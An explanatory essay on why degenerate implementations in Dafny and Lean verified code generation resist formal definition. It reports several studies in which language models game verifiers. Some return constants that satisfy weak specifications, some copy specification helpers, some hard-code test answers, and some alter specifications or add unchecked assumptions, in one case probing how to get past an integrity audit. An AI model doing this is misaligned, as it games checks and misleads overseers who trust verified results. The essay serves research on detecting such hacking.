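# Why "degenerate implementation" resists a formal definition in verified code generation

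## What a verifier checks and what people mean by a degenerate implementation

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise written description of what it should do. A proof covers every input the specification allows, while testing covers only the inputs someone chose to run. For decades few people outside specialist teams wrote such proofs, because a proof usually takes far more labour than the code. Language models now write both the program and the proof from a given specification. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) named this task vericoding in *A benchmark for vericoding* and assembled 12,504 specifications to test models on it.

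A proof of this kind shows only that the program meets its specification, so a program can pass without doing what it was meant to do. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AddMinimumRungs, a method that takes the heights of a ladder's rungs and the longest step a climber can make, and should return the smallest number of extra rungs that would make the ladder climbable. Its specification requires only that the result be non-negative. The original program calculates the number, but a replacement that only sets the result to 0 also passes the verifier. For a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with a longest step of 1, the original returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

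People who test specifications search for programs like that replacement, which they call degenerate implementations. Roughly, these are programs that satisfy the specification but miss its point. People have not agreed on a more precise definition.

### How Dafny and Lean verify a program

Dafny is a programming language with specifications built into its syntax. After the keyword `requires` the programmer writes a precondition, which limits the inputs the method has to handle. After `ensures` comes a postcondition, which the output must meet. A method that returns the larger of two integers looks like this:

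```
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (result: int)
  ensures result >= a
  ensures result >= b
  ensures result == a || result == b
{
  if a > b { return a; } else { return b; }
}
```

Dafny turns the annotated program into logical statements, called proof obligations, and passes them to the automatic solver Z3. If a > b, the method above returns a, so the solver has to prove that a >= a, that a >= b, and that a equals a or b. Otherwise the method returns b, and the same three conditions have to hold for b. For each obligation, the solver looks for values of a and b that would violate it. If it can prove that there are none, the obligation holds for all integers.

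For a loop, the programmer must supply an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass, because the solver cannot check an unlimited number of passes one by one. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) gives the example of a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n, where the invariant is that the running sum equals i(i + 1)/2 after i steps. Dafny checks that the invariant holds at the start, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the postcondition when the loop stops. Dafny also proves that the program terminates and avoids errors such as division by zero. According to Dafny's reference manual, the compiler then leaves the specification out of the executable, so the specification doesn't affect what the program does when it runs.

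When Dafny checks a call to a method, it uses the method's precondition and postcondition and ignores the body, so the rest of the code can rely only on the specification. The official Dafny tutorial demonstrates this with a method Abs, meant to return the absolute value of an integer, whose only postcondition is that the result is non-negative. Even with the correct body, Dafny cannot prove that Abs(3) equals 3, because the body `y := 0` would satisfy the same postcondition. The tutorial fixes this by adding postconditions until only the absolute value satisfies them.

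Lean is both a theorem prover and a programming language. The programmer writes the function as an ordinary definition and its correctness as a separate theorem. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of Lean programming tasks, includes a function that deletes the element at position k from an array. The precondition requires k to be smaller than the array's length. The postcondition requires the result to be one element shorter, with everything before position k unchanged and everything after it moved one place to the left. The theorem states that for every array and every k meeting the precondition, the function's output meets the postcondition. A person or a model must write the proof, usually as a series of commands called tactics, and a trusted core program called the kernel checks it.

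The two systems divide the labour differently, but the guarantee has the same form in both. Let M be the program and M(x) its output on input x. A specification S is a pair (P, Q), where P(x) is true when x meets the precondition and Q(x, y) is true when the postcondition accepts y as an output for x. M satisfies S when

Q(x, M(x)) holds for every x such that P(x) holds.

Silva and colleagues also define the set of outputs that a specification admits for a given input:

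A_S(x) = {y : Q(x, y)}.

In terms of this set, the guarantee is that M(x) belongs to A_S(x) for every allowed x. The notation assumes that M is deterministic, and y includes any changes M makes to memory. A specification is determinate if it admits exactly one output for every allowed input, and permissive if it admits more than one output for some allowed input. Silva and colleagues use the words "strong" and "weak".

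The guarantee does not rank the members of A_S(x). *Velvet*, a set of tutorial slides by Sergey, compares two programs that both start from x < 18 and must end with y >= 0. One sets y to 18 − x and the other sets y to 5, and they are equally correct under the specification. The newsletter Computer Things distinguishes this technical sense of "correct", conforming to a specification, from the everyday sense of having no bugs. A degenerate implementation is correct only in the technical sense.

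### One method under three specifications

The method Max is small enough to show the whole difficulty. Take the precondition to be that a and b are non-negative integers, and consider three postconditions:

1. result >= a
2. result >= a and result >= b
3. result >= a and result >= b, and result equals a or b

On the input a = 3, b = 5 they compare as follows.

| Specification | Admitted outputs for (3, 5) | `return a` gives 3 | `return a + b` gives 8 | True maximum gives 5 |
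|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1) | 3, 4, 5, 6, ... | admitted | admitted | admitted |
| (2) | 5, 6, 7, ... | not admitted | admitted | admitted |
| (3) | 5 | not admitted | not admitted | admitted |

The "admitted" entries need an argument for all inputs, because a single input can refute a program but cannot verify one. `return a` satisfies (1) because a >= a. `return a + b` satisfies (1) and (2) because the sum of two non-negative numbers is at least as large as each of them. For (3), the output has to be a or b. If a > b, it cannot be b, because b is less than a, so it must be a. By the same argument, the output must be b if b > a. If the two are equal, there is only one possible output. So every program that satisfies (3) returns the maximum.

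Specification (1) comes from *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025), which uses it to demonstrate an automatic check for postconditions that leave the output undetermined. It looks like a mistake nobody would make, but people do write specification (2). A Dafny reference sheet on a UNSW course site illustrates the keyword `ensures` with these two conditions on a method, `max`, that takes natural numbers, so `return a + b` would satisfy them. jbranchaud (2013) posted the same conditions as an answer to the Dafny tutorial's exercise on Max. A University of Washington lecture slide warns students about them with a program that returns |x| + |y|, which meets both conditions even for negative inputs, and gives (3) as the right postcondition.

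According to the slide, almost every specification has infinitely many programs that satisfy it. This is true even of (3), because it fixes the output but not the program text. A program can compute the maximum quickly, slowly, or after adding 1 and subtracting it again.

### Four everyday words

Someone who finds `return a` among the verified programs is likely to use one of four words for it.

- Trivial: the program does no real work, or the specification calls for none.
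- Vacuous: the proof succeeds because there was nothing to prove.
- Overfitted: the program is right on the inputs that someone checked and wrong on others.
- Gaming: the program's author exploited a gap in the specification instead of doing the task.

The literature uses "vacuous" and "trivial" loosely. *VerusEval* (2026) defines "vacuous" strictly, as meaning that no input can meet the precondition or every output meets the postcondition, so any program would pass. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) also applies the word to specifications that merely fail to capture the requirement. In one of its examples, a method that should return the largest number in a list returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7, and it verifies because the postcondition accepts any non-negative result. That proof is not vacuous in the strict sense, since the postcondition excludes −1. The meaning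 of "trivial" also varies. Bursuc and colleagues found that a handful of the specifications they inspected "admitted trivial solutions", whereas *Re:Form* (2025) reserves "trivial" for specifications with no substantive content and calls the rest "weak".

The words also describe different things. Triviality is a property of a program or a specification, and vacuity is a property of a proof. Overfitting is a relation between a program and the inputs it is checked on. Bursuc and colleagues withhold their unit tests from the models because a model could easily write code that passes only those tests. Gaming depends on how the program was produced. Tan uses "specification hacking" for a model that learns during training to exploit weak specifications, but a student who types `return a` by mistake has written the same program without gaming anything.

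### What a definition would have to do

A formal definition would classify a program as degenerate or not, given its specification and proof. To be useful to someone judging verified programs, it should meet three requirements.

A definition has to classify the clear cases correctly. `return a` under specification (1) and `return a + b` under (2) are degenerate. A program that returns the true maximum is not degenerate under (3). It is not degenerate under (1) either, because it is exactly what anyone would want even though the specification is poor. The definition therefore cannot count every program that satisfies (1) as degenerate.

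The verdict should also not change under harmless rewrites. Debian's *check_builtin_bts1440.i*, a test file for the C verifier Frama-C, states the postcondition of max in the form of (3). Debian's *max.c*, from another verification tool, requires a result that is at least x and at least y, and no greater than any other number with that property. Both specifications allow the same outputs for every input, so a program should not become degenerate when one replaces the other. Small changes to the program, such as writing `return a + 0` for `return a`, should not change the verdict either.

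Checks that look only at wording can fail here. Vempaty and colleagues built one that accepts a Dafny method if at least one of its `ensures` clauses mentions a predicate or function defined in the accompanying specification file. As they acknowledge, it rejects a meaningful postcondition written out directly in the method, and it accepts a clause that names a predicate which is always true. Moving a formula into a named predicate can therefore reverse the verdict without changing a single admitted output. (They offer the check as a test of file structure, for which it works, and not as a test of meaning.)

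The proper scope of this requirement is less clear. Two programs with the same outputs can differ in speed or in how they compute the answer, and one may want a definition that distinguishes them. But renaming a variable is harmless on any view, as is rewording a postcondition without changing what it allows.

The remaining requirement is that the definition use only the specification, the program and the proof. The verifier's verdict meets this requirement because anyone who has the files can run Dafny or Lean again and get the answer without asking the designer. A criterion is intrinsic if it meets this requirement and extrinsic if it also uses evidence of intent, such as a task description, expected outputs, a trusted reference program or a person's judgement.

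Intrinsic and extrinsic checks are both in use. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes an intrinsic check for Lean that replaces the statement to be proved with a meaningless placeholder and reruns the original proof. If the proof still goes through, it never depended on the statement, and the most likely cause is a set of contradictory assumptions. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) describes an extrinsic check that runs after a C program has passed verification. It compares the specification with the original English requirement and rejects the specification if it covers only matters such as memory safety or the range of the result.

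The distinction between the two needs care because evidence of intent can enter unnoticed. Bursuc and colleagues, for example, count a function's name as part of its specification. From the name "Max", a human reader can see what the designer wanted, and this is probably the main reason `return a` looks wrong at first sight. But renaming the method "F" is a harmless rewrite, since nothing the verifier checks depends on the name. An intrinsic criterion that survives rewriting must therefore be able to classify the implementation when the method is called "F".

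The ladder example has the same problem. Two verified programs return 462 and 0 for the same input, so the programs and the specification are enough to show that the specification is permissive. But calling the second program degenerate requires trusting the first as a reference for the intended behavior.

### Undefined and undecidable

"Nobody can say whether this program is degenerate" might mean that no definition exists, so there is no fact for a procedure to find, or that a definition exists but no algorithm applies it correctly in every case. Halting is the standard example of the second. A program either eventually stops on a given input or it doesn't, but Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no algorithm can determine which for all programs and inputs.

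A verifier can also fail to prove something that is true, a milder difficulty that is easy to confuse with the other two. The definition of a determinate specification is exact, but Silva and colleagues report a specification that met it and that Dafny at first failed to confirm. The method returned a list of sums, and Dafny did not automatically prove that two lists with equal entries are equal. Adding a few lines of proof fixed this. According to the Dafny tutorial, a proof fails either because the code does not match the specification or because the prover was not "clever" enough.

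These possibilities call for different evidence. A case that one tool cannot resolve shows only that the tool has limits. Showing that no algorithm can decide a given definition requires a proof about all algorithms, usually a reduction from a problem like halting. To show that no intrinsic definition exists, it would be enough to find two situations with the same specification, program and proof where the program should count as degenerate in only one, and no amount of computing power would help in that case.

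## What language models did with weak specifications in Dafny and Lean

For an MIT master's thesis dated May 2026, Tan trained a language model to write verified Dafny programs and came across some degenerate implementations along the way. The training rewarded the model only for satisfying the verifier, so wherever a specification was weak, the model could earn the reward without doing the task.

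### A training run in Dafny

The run started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, and used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The tasks were Python programming problems from the APPS collection, which Bursuc and colleagues had translated into Dafny for their vericoding benchmark. Each prompt contained an English description, a formal specification and a method with an empty body.

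Tan trained on 618 tasks and kept 265 for validation, for a total of 883. Bursuc and colleagues generated the same number of APPS tasks in Dafny before their quality checks cut the set to 677, so Tan's run probably included tasks that those checks had rejected.

An answer scored 1 if it compiled, verified and passed an anti-cheating check. It scored 0.1 if it compiled and passed the check but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. The check compared the `requires` and `ensures` clauses with the originals, ignoring whitespace, and rejected commands that disable the proof, such as `assume false`. The model wrote eight answers to each task, and the procedure compared each score with the rest of the group:

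advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose one answer verifies and the other seven only compile. The group mean is then 0.2125, the verified answer gets an advantage of about +2.6, and each of the others gets about −0.4. The calculation doesn't depend on how the answer met the specification, so a one-line body that verifies gets the same advantage as a real algorithm with loop invariants. A small model is much more likely to happen to produce the one-line body.

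The mean validation score rose from 0.022 before training to a peak of 0.581, then fell to 0.539 by the end. The score includes partial credit of 0.1 for answers that compiled but did not verify, so it can overstate the share that verified. At the best checkpoint, that share was between 53%, if all the other answers compiled, and 58%, if none did. Before training, it was at most 2.2% and could have been zero.

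To find out where the gains came from, Tan read the answers logged at every checkpoint for five validation tasks. The answers grew shorter during training and soon barely changed between checkpoints. Verified answers often consisted of a small method body or one call to an existing function. Some other answers had converged on code that compiles but doesn't verify, which the 0.1 credit encourages. Five tasks out of 265 are enough to show how a model can earn the score, but they provide little evidence of how often it did so, and the thesis doesn't estimate the share of degenerate programs.

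One of the five tasks was Cowbell Packing. With the precondition shortened to a comment and the model's one-line answer filled in, it reads:

```
method solve(n: int, k: int, L: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  // precondition: the input is well formed
  ensures result >= 0
{
  // the model's whole answer:
  result := 0;
}
```

The postcondition doesn't mention n, k or L, so A_S(x) is the set of all non-negative integers for every input. The ladder example had the same gap.

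Another logged task, Farm-area, went wrong differently:

```
// helper that belongs to the specification
function RemainingFarmArea(a: int, b: int): int
  // precondition: the dimensions are valid
{
  a * b - a - b + 1
}

// method that the model has to complete
method solve(a: int, b: int) returns (result: int)
  // precondition: the dimensions are valid
  ensures result == RemainingFarmArea(a, b)
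  ensures result >= 0
{
  // the model writes this part
}
```

The model's answer was `result := RemainingFarmArea(a, b);`. The specification allows only one result for each input. For a = 5 and b = 4, that result is 20 − 5 − 4 + 1 = 12, and the program returns 12. Tan objects that the model took the computation from the specification when it was supposed to write the computation itself, a fault the thesis calls specification leakage.

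The thesis describes both answers, its two main examples, as specification hacking, but both passed the anti-cheating check because neither changed a clause or assumed anything. They also pass a stricter test that Tan defines. An answer is a "strict success" if it verifies, preserves the specification and contains no forbidden constructs, and the "hack rate" is the share of verified answers that fail this test. Both answers, including `result := 0`, are therefore strict successes and add nothing to the hack rate.

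To address this, Tan filtered the Dafny tasks in the vericoding benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rated each task from 0 to 3 on how faithfully the specification matched the intended task, how much of the solution it leaked, and how difficult the task was. Keeping only the tasks with faithful specifications, little leakage and some difficulty reduced the set from 2,334 to 1,149. This kept only 196 of the 677 APPS tasks (29%), compared with 294 of the 443 tasks (66%) from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs.

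The 1,185 rejected tasks may include some that were dropped for being too easy, so the total is not a count of weak specifications. The ratings are an extrinsic check, since a model compared each specification with a description of what someone wanted. They work as a filter, but a faithfulness score of 2 isn't based on a formal definition.

A new run on the filtered tasks reached 0.247 on held-out tasks and ended at 0.097. Tan takes the lower scores as a sign that the reward had become stricter. That is plausible, but the filtered tasks were also harder by design, came from more sources and used a different answer format, so we can't tell from the drop how much of the earlier 0.581 came from weak specifications.

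### Weak specifications in Lean

The Lean part of the vericoding benchmark has similar gaps. One task is convolution, which combines two lists of numbers by multiplying their entries and adding up the products along each diagonal. For [1, 2] and [3, 4], the result is [3, 10, 8]. The specification requires only that, if neither list is empty, the output's length be the sum of the two input lengths minus one, so [0, 0, 0] would also pass. Bursuc and colleagues give the task as an example of an underspecified source, but they don't show any model's answer to it. Their translation of the task into Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, has the same weakness.

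They do show a model's answer to another Lean task, which was to sort a list and remove its duplicates. The specification requires the result to be sorted and, for every x, to satisfy

x ∈ result ↔ (x ∈ l ∧ result.count x = 1)

where l is the input list. The model returned the empty list for every input, and Lean accepted the proof. If the result is empty, "x ∈ result" is false for every x. The right-hand side is false too, because x appears zero times in the result and not once. The equivalence therefore holds.

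The author presumably meant that the result has the same elements as l and contains each of them once. Because the count is inside the equivalence, a program can leave out any element. The specification admits every sorted list without repeats whose elements come from l. The task file includes a unit test whose input has six distinct values, so 2⁶ = 64 outputs satisfy the specification on that input. The expected output, [0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123], is one of them and the empty list is another. Running the test would have shown that the program does not return the expected output.

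This specification came from *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark designed to prevent this problem. People wrote its 161 Lean specifications by hand, spending an average of 25 minutes on each and another 15 on review. Thakur and colleagues had criticised an earlier Lean benchmark, FVAPPS, because its automatically generated specifications could accept a program that always returns zero.

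Sosso, Arora and Spitters (*Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, 2026) later ran three AI agent systems over all 161 CLEVER entries and reported arguably erroneous specifications in 80 of them. The CLEVER team reviewed the findings and accepted every one. The 80 include errors of any kind, so the count doesn't show how many specifications were too weak. A separate study, which Sosso and colleagues cite, used automatically generated tests and flagged 18 entries, 16 of them for underspecified postconditions.

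The audit also supports an objection from Ye and colleagues, who built VERINA, the other Lean benchmark of this kind. They object that CLEVER grades a model's specification by requiring a proof that it is equivalent to the reference, which assumes that the reference is sound and complete. VERINA can use test cases when its prover cannot determine whether a specification is correct. But VERINA also contains errors. In preliminary experiments on both benchmarks, the strongest agents that Sosso and colleagues tried found mistakes in the specifications and reference programs.

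Bursuc and colleagues provide the best available estimate of how common the problem is, though their sample was small. They inspected five successful answers for each combination of language and source, at most 125 programs in total. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations.

The benchmark paper does not regard a trivial answer to a weak specification as cheating. It considers the answer correct and the flawed specification a valid task, though not the intended one. Tan's thesis describes the same behavior as hacking, although Tan is also an author of the benchmark paper. The two works agree about what the programs do but differ over whether the task is the formal specification or the problem it was meant to express.

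### When the model writes the specification

*Re:Form* trained Qwen models of several sizes to write specifications for given programs. At first, it rewarded them only for specifications that compiled and that Dafny could prove the program satisfied. An almost empty specification is the easiest to prove, and the models drifted toward weak ones.

One of the programs searches an n-by-n grid for a cell marked "p". The reference postcondition requires the returned position to lie inside the grid and the cell there to contain "p". A model trained with the verification reward wrote a postcondition that requires only that both coordinates be at least −1 and less than n. On a 3-by-3 grid with a single marked cell, the reference postcondition allows one position, while the model's allows 16.

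The remedy was an additional reward for specifications at least as strong as the reference. Let (P_ref, Q_ref) be the reference specification and (P_gen, Q_gen) the generated one. Dafny has to prove two implications for all inputs and outputs:

P_ref ⇒ P_gen

P_ref ⇒ (Q_gen ⇒ Q_ref)

The upper line ensures that the new specification covers every input the reference covers. The lower line ensures that, on those inputs, the new specification admits no output the reference excludes. That is, A_gen(x) is a subset of A_ref(x) whenever P_ref(x) holds.

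For the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, the results were as follows. The last column divides the third by the second.

| Training | Verified | At least as strong as the reference | Share of verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples only | 62.9% | 34.2% | 54% |
| With verification reward | 92.6% | 37.3% | 40% |
| With comparison to the reference | 85.9% | 55.3% | 64% |

The verification reward raised the share of answers that verified by about 30 percentage points, but it raised the share that were as strong as the reference by only 3 points. Comparing answers with the reference led to somewhat fewer verified answers but many more strong ones.

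This is only as good as the reference. *Re:Form* calls its references "ground truth", but Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them, and Dafny confirmed only that the programs satisfied them. If a reference is weak, a model can match it and get the full reward.

Strength is also hard to judge by reading a specification. For the grid program, the paper prints a specification from the improved training and describes it as strictly stronger than the reference. As printed, however, its postconditions cover only the cases where both coordinates are −1 or neither is, so they allow the position (−1, 0), which the reference excludes.

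The grid program was written before its weak specification and may well find the marked cell every time, so the specification's weakness doesn't make the program degenerate. The weakness becomes a problem if someone later uses the specification to judge a different program.

### Three complaints about a verified program

The cases above involve different complaints, and a definition that fits one of them need not fit the others.

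| Complaint | What is wrong | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | The program returns something the designer would not accept | Cowbell Packing; the empty list for sorting; a list of zeros for convolution |
| Bypassed exercise | The output is right, but the program gets it in a way that defeats the purpose of the task | Farm-area |
| Altered task | The submission changes what it had to prove, or assumes it | A weakened `ensures` clause; an added `assume false` |

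Let A_I(x) be the set of outputs the designer would accept for input x. The wrong-output complaint is that M(x) lies in A_S(x) but outside A_I(x) for some allowed x. A_I does not appear in any file that the verifier reads. As with the ladder, the specification of Cowbell Packing allows many answers but does not identify which of them the designer wanted. Other researchers have deliberately produced programs with this fault by weakening specifications in Verus and by writing adversarial programs in Lean.

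The farm-area program does not have this fault, because its output is right for every valid input. Calling `RemainingFarmArea` is fine for someone who only needs the area, but it is a problem for a researcher who wants a model to learn to write algorithms, because the model is rewarded for copying a name.

A rule about the program text can block the copied call. In Dafny, executable code cannot call a function marked `ghost`, which exists only for specifications and proofs. Bursuc and colleagues use ghost functions as a partial safeguard. But the model could still copy the computation itself by writing `a * b - a - b + 1` in the body. That program is hard to call degenerate, since most programmers would write the same line.

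Thakur and colleagues try to prevent copying by writing specifications that Lean cannot execute. They illustrate this with a function that should return true exactly when a list q is a palindrome and its sum is at most w. When the specification stated this condition directly, OpenAI's GPT-4o copied it into the program, and the proof needed little more than unfolding definitions. They then replaced the condition with four implications:

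1. If the result is true, q is a palindrome.
2. If the result is true, the sum is at most w.
3. If q is not a palindrome, the result is false.
4. If the sum is not at most w, the result is false.

GPT-4o now wrote a program that compares the list with its reverse, and its attempted proof failed. Thakur and colleagues count this as an improvement because the model could no longer rely on copying. But (3) only restates (1), and (4) restates (2). None of the four requires the result to be true when the list qualifies, so a program that always returns false satisfies the whole specification as printed, although the original specification excluded it.

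Some functions may have no specification that avoids leakage. Thakur and colleagues left out a task to compute an MD5 checksum, a short code derived from a file by a fixed series of operations. They found no suitable Lean library for it and noted that the specification would have to describe the exact computation. Any correct program for such a task would look much like its specification, so resemblance between the two cannot be the test for whether a model bypassed the exercise.

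### Altered tasks can be defined exactly

An altered task is much easier to deal with because the original is available for comparison. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) run a two-part "integrity audit" on every program their model submits during training.

One part extracts the specification from the submission and compares it with the original. It compares parsed clauses rather than raw text, so a model may change the layout, rename a local variable or reorder independent clauses. The submission fails if it weakens a postcondition, strengthens a precondition, drops a clause or narrows a type.

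The other part searches for constructs that make the verifier accept an obligation without a proof, such as unchecked assumptions, axioms, lemmas with no proof, and instructions to skip part of the program. The audit ignores comments and text strings, and allows any such construct that the task's author had already used.

In general terms, let T be the original task file and U the submission. Let spec(F) be the parsed specification in a file F, and let skip(F) be the set of places where F makes the verifier accept something unproved. Then U has altered the task exactly when

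spec(U) ≠ spec(T), or skip(U) contains something that is not in skip(T).

A program can check both conditions from the two files, so nobody has to know what the designer wanted, or even what the specification means. The same approach works when the implementation is also given and the model has to add only the proof. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) describes a model that changed `b := a + 1` to `b := a` in the program it was supposed to verify. The paper's checker removes the proof annotations from the submission and requires the rest to be identical to the original program.

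The definition is strict enough that the audit may reject a harmless rewrite, such as a postcondition reworded to admit the same outputs. That seems acceptable here, because the rules tell the model to return the specification unchanged. A criterion for degenerate programs could not be so strict, because a harmless rewrite must not change whether a program counts as degenerate.

The list of forbidden constructs is a weaker point. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the audit is only as strong as the list for the language in use. The lists vary, and people extend them as they think of new tricks. Bursuc and colleagues worried that a model might open a comment in one block of code and close it in another, so that the specification in between disappeared, though no model did this. But a missing entry is a mistake in the list, not a borderline case, because a command that makes the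 verifier skip a proof clearly belongs there.

Ma and colleagues reproduce an episode in which no output could have satisfied the specification. The model recognized this and added an unchecked assumption, and the verifier then reported every obligation as proved. Because of the audit, the model received a penalty instead of a bonus. In its next turn, it considered whether a differently phrased assumption would pass the check.

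Their scoring penalizes such attempts. A program that verifies with its specification intact scores between 2 and 3, an honest partial attempt between 0 and 1, and a program that verifies only because it altered the specification between −1 and 0. A program that assumes a proof obligation instead of proving it scores −2 or less, which is worse than submitting nothing. In runs with their largest model, audit failures fell to near zero on DafnyBench and to 0.4% of submissions when the model wrote code for tasks based on real software projects.

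Under these rules, `result := 0` would score between 2 and 3 on Cowbell Packing, and so would the farm-area program on its own task. Both programs leave every clause in place and assume nothing. To catch either one, a definition must address the program's outputs or how it computes them.

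## Can a degenerate implementation be recognised by being trivial?

The answer to Cowbell Packing and the empty-list answer to the sorting task are both one-line programs that return the same thing for every input. Perhaps that is what makes them degenerate. Checking this requires a definition of "trivial" that someone could apply without knowing what the designer wanted. For a program M with precondition P, there are four obvious candidates:

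- Constant output: there is a value c such that M(x) = c for every x that meets P.
- Ignored input: one of M's inputs never affects the result. That is, M(x) = M(x′) whenever x and x′ both meet P and differ only in that input.
- Short body: the body of M has at most k lines, for some fixed k.
- Short description: the shortest program with the same outputs as M has at most k characters, for some fixed k.

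All four are intrinsic, but each gets some clear cases wrong.

### Five programs against the four tests

Two of the test programs have the same body, `result := 0`. One is the degenerate answer to the ladder task, and the other computes the remainder when n(n + 1) is divided by 2. Either n or n + 1 is even, so the product is even and 0 is always the right answer.

Two more are the farm-area formula, `a * b - a - b + 1`, and an ordinary insertion sort, both correct. The last is a long lookup table for the ladder task:

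```
if rungs[..] == [463] && dist == 1 { result := 462; }
else if rungs[..] == [1, 3, 5, 10] && dist == 2 { result := 2; }
// ... thousands more entries ...
else { result := 0; }
```

Every branch returns a non-negative number, so the table satisfies the ladder specification. It returns the correct answer for the ladders it lists but not for most others. If the only rung is at 464 and the longest step is 1, the answer should be 463, but the table returns 0 unless someone has added that entry.

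The results below assume that a short body has at most three lines. They also assume that the limit for a short description lies somewhere between the description lengths of the farm formula and the sort.

| Program | Right verdict | Constant output | Ignored input | Short body | Short description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `result := 0`, ladder | degenerate | flagged | flagged | flagged | flagged |
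| `result := 0`, parity | acceptable | flagged (wrong) | flagged (wrong) | flagged (wrong) | flagged (wrong) |
| Farm-area formula | acceptable | passed | passed | flagged (wrong) | flagged (wrong) |
| Lookup table, ladder | degenerate | passed (wrong) | passed (wrong) | passed (wrong) | passed (wrong) |
| Insertion sort | acceptable | passed | passed | passed | passed |

Every test wrongly flags the parity program and misses the lookup table. Better measurements of the body would not fix the error on parity, because that program and the degenerate ladder program have identical bodies. Their proofs differ, however. For the ladder, Dafny has to show only that 0 >= 0, while a full specification of the parity task requires a proof that n(n + 1) is always even.

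Language models do write lookup tables. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent whose "compiler" was a 2,900-line hash table of memorized test inputs, almost twice as long as the paper's genuine reference program for a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines). *X-Coder* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 700 answers to competition problems, 60 of which contained a hacking pattern. Of these 60, 56 hard-coded sample inputs and outputs, and only 4 gave a constant or similar guess. A search for constant programs would therefore have missed nearly all of these 60.

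Both studies used tests to judge programs, and tests are easier to pass by memorizing than a verifier is. A lookup table can pass a test suite by covering the tested inputs, but to pass a verifier it must also return an output that the specification allows for every other input. This is easy with the ladder specification, which allows 0 for every input.

### Correct constants and irrelevant inputs

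The parity task is contrived, but real tasks can have constant answers too. LeetCode's *Stone Game* starts with an even number of piles in a row, containing an odd total number of stones. Alice and Bob take turns removing a whole pile from either end, Alice first, and whoever collects more stones wins. The program must return true if Alice wins when both play optimally.

Alice can always win, as tamnd explains in *LeetCode 877*. If the piles are numbered from 0, one end of the row starts with an even number and the other with an odd one. When Alice takes the even-numbered pile, both ends are odd, so Bob has to take an odd-numbered pile and expose an even one. She can repeat this to collect every even-numbered pile, or use the same method to collect every odd-numbered pile. The total number of stones is odd, so one group holds more, and she chooses that group. With piles of 5, 3, 4 and 5,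 the even-numbered piles hold 9 stones and the odd-numbered ones hold 8.

So `return True` is a correct solution, although it never reads the piles. tamnd also gives a longer solution that works out the best result for every stretch of the row. It reads all the piles but still always returns true. The constant-output test flags both solutions, while a length test may flag only the short one, even though they agree on every input.

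The ignored-input test catches some programs that the constant-output test misses. For example, it catches `return a` as an answer to Max, because the output varies with `a` but never depends on `b`. It doesn't catch `return a + b`, which uses both inputs but is also wrong.

The definition also gives odd results when one input determines another. Suppose a method receives a list and its length n, and the precondition requires n to be the true length. No two allowed inputs differ only in n, so every program for this task "ignores" n by the definition, including the correct ones. If the test were instead whether n appears in the code, a program could pass by adding `n - n` to its result.

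### Why length depends on the language

Tan took the shrinking answers during training as a sign of specification hacking. That is reasonable evidence across a whole training run, but length is much weaker evidence about a single program. Both of the thesis's main examples had one-line answers, but only the one for Cowbell Packing returned wrong outputs.

Length also depends on what the language provides. An insertion sort in Lean might look like this, where `place` puts a number into its position in a sorted list:

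```
def place (x : Int) : List Int → List Int
  | [] => [x]
  | y :: ys => if x ≤ y then x :: y :: ys else y :: place x ys

def insertionSort : List Int → List Int
  | [] => []
  | x :: xs => place x (insertionSort xs)
```

The hand-written sort takes six lines. Lean's core library already defines a merge sort in *Init.Data.List.Sort.Basic*, so `xs.mergeSort` does the same job in one. A three-line minimum would therefore accept the hand-written sort but reject the library call. The farm-area formula would need a loop in a language without multiplication, and might then pass.

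Even within one language, the same result can take more or less code. The farm-area formula uses four arithmetic operations, while (a − 1)(b − 1) gives the same number with three. And anyone who wants a degenerate program to pass a length test can add dead code, meaning code that has no effect on the result:

```
var t := 0;
t := t + 1;
t := t + 1;
result := 0;
```

This body has four lines and returns the same output as before. Dafny also accepts it, and adding more lines of the same kind would get it past any fixed length limit. A length test therefore violates the requirement that harmless rewrites not change the verdict.

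### The shortest possible description

An obvious fix is to simplify the program before measuring it. The most extreme version is to measure the shortest program that does the same thing. This idea comes from Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed language, that produces a given object, such as a piece of text.

Here, let K_L(M) be the length of the shortest program in language L that gives the same outputs as M on all allowed inputs. Dead code and renamed variables do not affect it, because they do not change the outputs. (Applying the measure to the program's text would bring the problem back, since random comments make a text harder to compress.)

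The choice of language still matters, though the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two general-purpose languages L1 and L2, there is a constant c such that, for every program M,

|K_L1(M) − K_L2(M)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter, a program that runs programs written in another language. Putting an L2 interpreter written in L1 in front of the shortest L2 description of M gives a description of M in L1. This adds only the length of the interpreter, which does not depend on M. The same works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

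A constant of a few thousand hardly matters for a description of a million characters. But the farm-area formula has fewer than 20 characters and the insertion sort above has a couple of hundred, so c can easily exceed the difference between them. A language could even have a single-character command for sorting and no multiplication, which would make the sort the shorter program. A fixed limit on K_L would then give different results in different languages.

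There is also no algorithm that computes Kolmogorov complexity for every object. If there were, a short program could use it to search for the first text with a complexity above a billion characters and print it. That program would be a description of the text far shorter than a billion characters, which is a contradiction. A shorter equivalent program gives an upper limit on K_L(M), but in general nobody can be sure that it is the shortest.

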